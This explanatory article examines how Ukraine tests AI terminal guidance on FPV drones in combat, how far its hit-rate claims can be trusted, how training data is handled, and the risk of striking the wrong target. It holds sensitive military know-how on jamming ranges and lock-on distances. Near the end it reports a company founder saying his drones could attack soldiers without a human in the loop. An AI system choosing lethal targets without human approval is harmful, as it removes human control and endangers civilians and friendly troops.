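Ukraine tests much of its AI-guided equipment by using it in combat. Companies give new versions to front-line units, the units fly them against Russian forces, and engineers change the software based on the crews' reports. Most of the weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive-carrying aircraft that a pilot steers by watching their camera feed. Companies add AI mainly to counter radio jamming. When a jammer blocks the pilot's signal, an ordinary drone crashes or keeps flying straight.

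AI guidance spread quickly. Only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely had it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). By the end of 2025, one company, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 guidance modules, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). Drones under full human control were still far more common.

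### How a drone keeps to its target

The pilot flies the drone towards the target area and searches with its camera. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) describes how the pilot then hands control to a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. After finding a lorry, the pilot places it in the zoomed part of the picture and flips a switch. A red square appears around the lorry and the module takes over. One algorithm follows the lorry from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the lorry's outline. If the lorry drifts left in the picture, the drone turns left to follow it.

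Once the pilot locks on to a target, the drone steers itself with its onboard camera and computer, so it no longer needs a radio signal. Portable Russian jammers protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. A pilot who locks on from 500 metres away can therefore hand over control before the drone reaches the jamming.

The pilot decides what to attack and when to hand over control. Until the radio link fails, the pilot can also adjust the aim or take back control. After that, nobody can stop the drone. NORDA's first modules could guide an attack from 400 metres, and by summer 2025 an update had extended this to 2,000 metres. At 70 miles per hour, about the top speed of a small quadcopter, the update lengthened the final approach from 13 seconds to just over a minute. The longer range helps against jammers, but it also leaves more time for a civilian car to drive up beside the target after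 the pilot's last chance to abort.

### Where the 70 to 80% figure comes from

The most quoted claim about these drones is that AI guidance raises their hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The claim comes from the CSIS paper. The evidence it gives is that several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed the figures were correct. The paper does not report the number of flights or describe a control group.

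Eight months earlier, Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Ukraine's state-backed defence technology agency Brave1, had forecast a figure of 80% in Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (2024). The introduction to an essay by Kirichenko (2025), published by the US Army War College, gives the same numbers as a result already achieved, stating that AI has raised accuracy from 30–50% to around 80%. CSIS's interviewees may have had flight records to support their figures, but nobody has published any.

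| Hit rate with AI guidance | Who gave it | Flights | Rate without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80% | Makarchuk, as a forecast | None | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots |
| 70–80% | CSIS's interviewees | Not reported | 10–20% |
| Over 70% | A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee drone | Not reported | Not reported |
| 100% | First trials of The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module | 10 | Not reported |
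| About 50% | A pilot using TFL-1 in combat | 20 | Not reported |

The gain depends heavily on which pilots are used for comparison. CSIS also reports success rates of 10–15% for most small FPV missions and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. A rate of 75% is five times 15% but only one and a half times 50%. The commander of a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit, identified only as Michael, thought a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment could reach 80% without AI. The unit had tried AI guidance a couple of times with "quite inconclusive" results, according to Euromaidan Press' summary of a Forbes report.

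*AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, by Velhan, cites two results for the TFL-1 module from Le Monde, one from trials and one from combat. Both samples are small. The module hit its target in every trial but in only 10 of 20 combat strikes, which is consistent with a true combat hit rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. Even so, if the module had worked equally well in both settings, there would have been less than a 1% chance of all the misses occurring in combat. The conditions, targets or crews probably differed. Defence Matters points out that no third party has verified the module's headline figures and that its makers have not published a false-lock rate.

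### Why combat hit rates can mislead

Crews choose which drone to send at which target, and this choice alone could produce most of the reported gain. Suppose any drone, guided or not, hits 80% of lone vehicles on open roads and 10% of vehicles hidden under trees. If crews send 90% of their ordinary drones at hidden vehicles and the rest at lone vehicles on open roads, those drones will hit 17% of their targets. If crews reverse that split for guided drones, the guided drones will hit 73%. Their hit rate would be about four times as high even though the guidance had no effect.

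The choice of targets can also make guidance look worse than it is. Near the village of Borysivka, jamming stopped two ordinary drones, and a Bumblebee then reached the building they had been trying to hit. Teams with Bumblebees fly only important missions, according to The New York Times, and valuable targets often have the best jammers. Other factors may make the results look better. The drone has no night camera, so its results come from daylight flights, and its makers appear to have chosen some of Ukraine's best-managed units to fly it.

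The hit rate also depends on which flights are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 50 reach a point where the pilot can lock on, and 40 of those hit. The guidance has worked 80% of the time, but only 40% of the drones launched hit their targets. Engineers need the 80% figure to improve the software, and commanders need the 40% figure to decide how many drones to send. The Bumblebee pamphlet claims a "direct-hit rate via autonomous terminal guidance", which may leave out drones lost on the way.

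Units have reasons to report successes more carefully than failures. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* describes a points scheme in which crews earn an extra point for each confirmed target they destroy with a guided drone. Each point is worth about 10,000 hryvnias (roughly $240) of equipment on Brave1's marketplace. The extra point encourages crews to try the new technology, and the need for confirmation makes it harder to invent hits. But crews gain nothing by recording failures, such as a drone locking onto a bush.

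Public totals similarly omit the number of launches, which is needed to calculate a hit rate. ArmyInform's *Over 4,200 targets in half a winter* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Nemesis Brigade hit more than 4,200 targets in the first half of winter and shows verified targets on an online scoreboard. If each launch could hit at most one target, the hit rate would be about 84% with 5,000 launches and about 11% with 40,000.

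The evidence that guidance helps against jamming is fairly good, but the size of the average gain is unknown. A pilot with the call sign Mex said in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) that his unit could not have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without the guidance. Russian soldiers, who had no reason to advertise a Ukrainian weapon, also reported that Bumblebees flew smoothly through jamming.

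A brigade could measure how guidance affects the hit rate with a simple trial. Pilots would choose a target first, then be randomly assigned a guided or an ordinary drone to attack it. The brigade would count every launch, including drones lost on the way. If guidance raised the hit rate from 40% to 60%, about 200 flights would usually be enough to detect the difference. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, cites an estimate that one brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month. Commanders would reasonably refuse to leave an urgent target to chance, but while guided drones are scarce, they would lose little by assigning them at random to routine targets.

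### From battlefield video to a new model

Training data can quickly become obsolete during a war. In 2022 the Avengers team at Ukraine's defence ministry trained models on footage from roadside cameras to recognise Russian vehicles. The models became much less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine and the fighting settled into front lines. The team switched to drone video, in which vehicles appeared at different sizes and angles.

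Avengers then set common rules for labelling footage, covering details such as resolution and season, and built a large shared dataset. It also keeps a separate validation set that includes tanks in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. Using this set is a sensible way to look for distribution shift, but the set could serve as an independent test only if the companies that train the models never see it.

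A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its drone's camera and flying height. It trains its model on government computers, so the footage stays there, and only the encrypted model goes onto the drone. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, told Breaking Defense that datasets are often specific to one sector of the front. Small models trained on such data are easy to retrain, but a good result in one sector is weak evidence of how a model will perform in the next. Foreign demand for the footage is also growing. The firm Enabled Intelligence is to use 500,000 hours of it to train AI for drones, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026).

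Testers most need footage of what a drone does after jamming cuts its link to the pilot, but the pilot's video stops at that moment, and the explosion then destroys whatever the drone recorded on board. Unless a second drone films the attack, engineers may never find out whether the guidance failed, the motor stopped or a soldier shot the drone down.

### One fault and its repair

The first Bumblebee drones, made by a venture led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, were hard to fly. Serhii, a combat pilot and the chief technical consultant of Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, says they needed a professional pilot. In December 2024 a test team near Kupiansk began flying them on progressively harder missions, with the manufacturer's engineers on call. Pilots told the engineers which features worked and which did not, and the developers analysed flight data. The developers then released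 software updates, which the teams downloaded remotely and the pilots used in combat. Serhii says a beginner can now fly the drone.

The same process expanded the range of targets the drone could attack. In January 2025, a Bumblebee stopped a moving lorry. In April, after more updates, two Bumblebees disabled an armoured vehicle that carried a jammer and was covered in anti-drone protection. No update could add the missing night camera, but Serhii expects the next generation of the drone to have one.

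This is much faster than waiting for a final test report, and the pilots' requests came from real missions. But the public accounts do not include hit rates before and after any update, or mention regression tests. Pilots were also gaining experience while the software improved, which may explain some of the progress.

### Brave1's trials for foreign companies

In July 2025 Brave1 opened a similar route, Test in Ukraine, to foreign companies. A company sends its product, trains Ukrainian users online and waits for their reports, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025). The scheme also has a testing ground with near-combat conditions, according to dev.ua. About 45 companies had applied by 12 August, with products including drones, missiles and AI systems (DefenseMirror's *Some 45 Foreign Firms Apply To Test Weapons in Ukraine*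 (2025)).

Like a good operational test, these trials involve ordinary military users and a real enemy. Training the soldiers online also shows whether they can use the product without its engineers beside them. But the companies receive the reports, and a company that gets one good and one bad report can advertise only the good one. Brave1 could prevent this by registering each trial in advance and publishing a short result for every product, without details that would help Russia.

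*Ukraine Launches Platform for Foreign AI-Enabled Weapons Testing in Active War Zone* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classes the platform as a hazard, although it reports no harm. The testing ground is the right place to first find dangerous faults in AI-guided weapons, such as a drone that turns back towards its crew.

### What pilots learn

Learning to use the guidance takes between 30 minutes and a day, according to CSIS, and Ukrainian drone schools now teach it alongside manual flying. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports a claim that new operators can learn TFL-1 in about ten seconds. That is believable for learning to turn the guidance on, but pilots need longer to learn when not to use it.

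TFL-1 pilots choose between manual tracking, AI targeting, and a neural-network mode for armoured vehicles, depending on what the module can recognise. Michael found that a target had to stand out from its background and that locking on was especially difficult in summer. An engineer who had worked with TFL-1 said that soldiers on foot were very hard to recognise reliably without advanced optics. A pilot who sees a figure among leafy trees should therefore probably stay in manual control, while the guidance is well suited to a lorry on a bare road.

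The published accounts contain advice like this from individual pilots but no formal rules for turning the guidance off. Instructors could use a simulator to teach pilots when to turn it off, mixing correct locks with scenes in which the red square settles on a shadow or jumps from one vehicle to another as they pass.

Pilots also have to check whose vehicle they have marked. During a NORDA demonstration, the test pilot turned the unarmed drone around, and the software briefly gave him the option to lock onto the van he was sitting in. The system was working as designed, because identifying friendly forces was the pilot's job. The demonstration was easier than combat, with a single slow vehicle in daylight and no trees or power lines in the way.

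### Strikes on the wrong target

Like battle damage assessments, hit rates do not show whether the crew chose the right target. At Borysivka the Bumblebee struck the chosen building, but nobody could tell whether it had harmed any Russian soldiers. No public figures show how often guided drones in Ukraine hit civilians, friendly troops or an object the pilot did not choose. Random audits like those proposed for Maven could include a sample of strike videos but would miss strikes that nobody filmed.

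Ukraine says a human must make every decision to strike. DroneXL (2026) reports that the guidance on the Kolibri, a state-certified drone with The Fourth Law's module, still works this way. It also reports that Ukraine had kept people choosing the targets of long-range drones because these spend hours over civilian areas. But software increasingly finds the target first. Martyshchenko (2026), reporting for Radio Svoboda, quotes a soldier who says the AI can mark a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. A pilot who approves such a target is relying on the software to identify it as well as to steer the drone.

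According to Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes, Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). It is unclear from Brown's description whether a person approves each target. The founder of the company X-Drone told The New York Times that its quadcopters could attack soldiers without a human in the loop if communications failed, though it was unclear whether this had happened.

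Combat is a poor way to test how these drones choose targets, because testers would learn that a drone mistakes ambulances for military lorries only after it attacked an ambulance. Testers can look for this mistake on a range, using unarmed drones and a mix of military lorries, ambulances, buses and Ukrainian vehicles. To support a 1% limit on attacks on ambulances, they would again need 299 independent trials with no such attack. They could then repeat the trials in snow, at dusk and with the radio link cut, and use new combat footage to decide which conditions to add.
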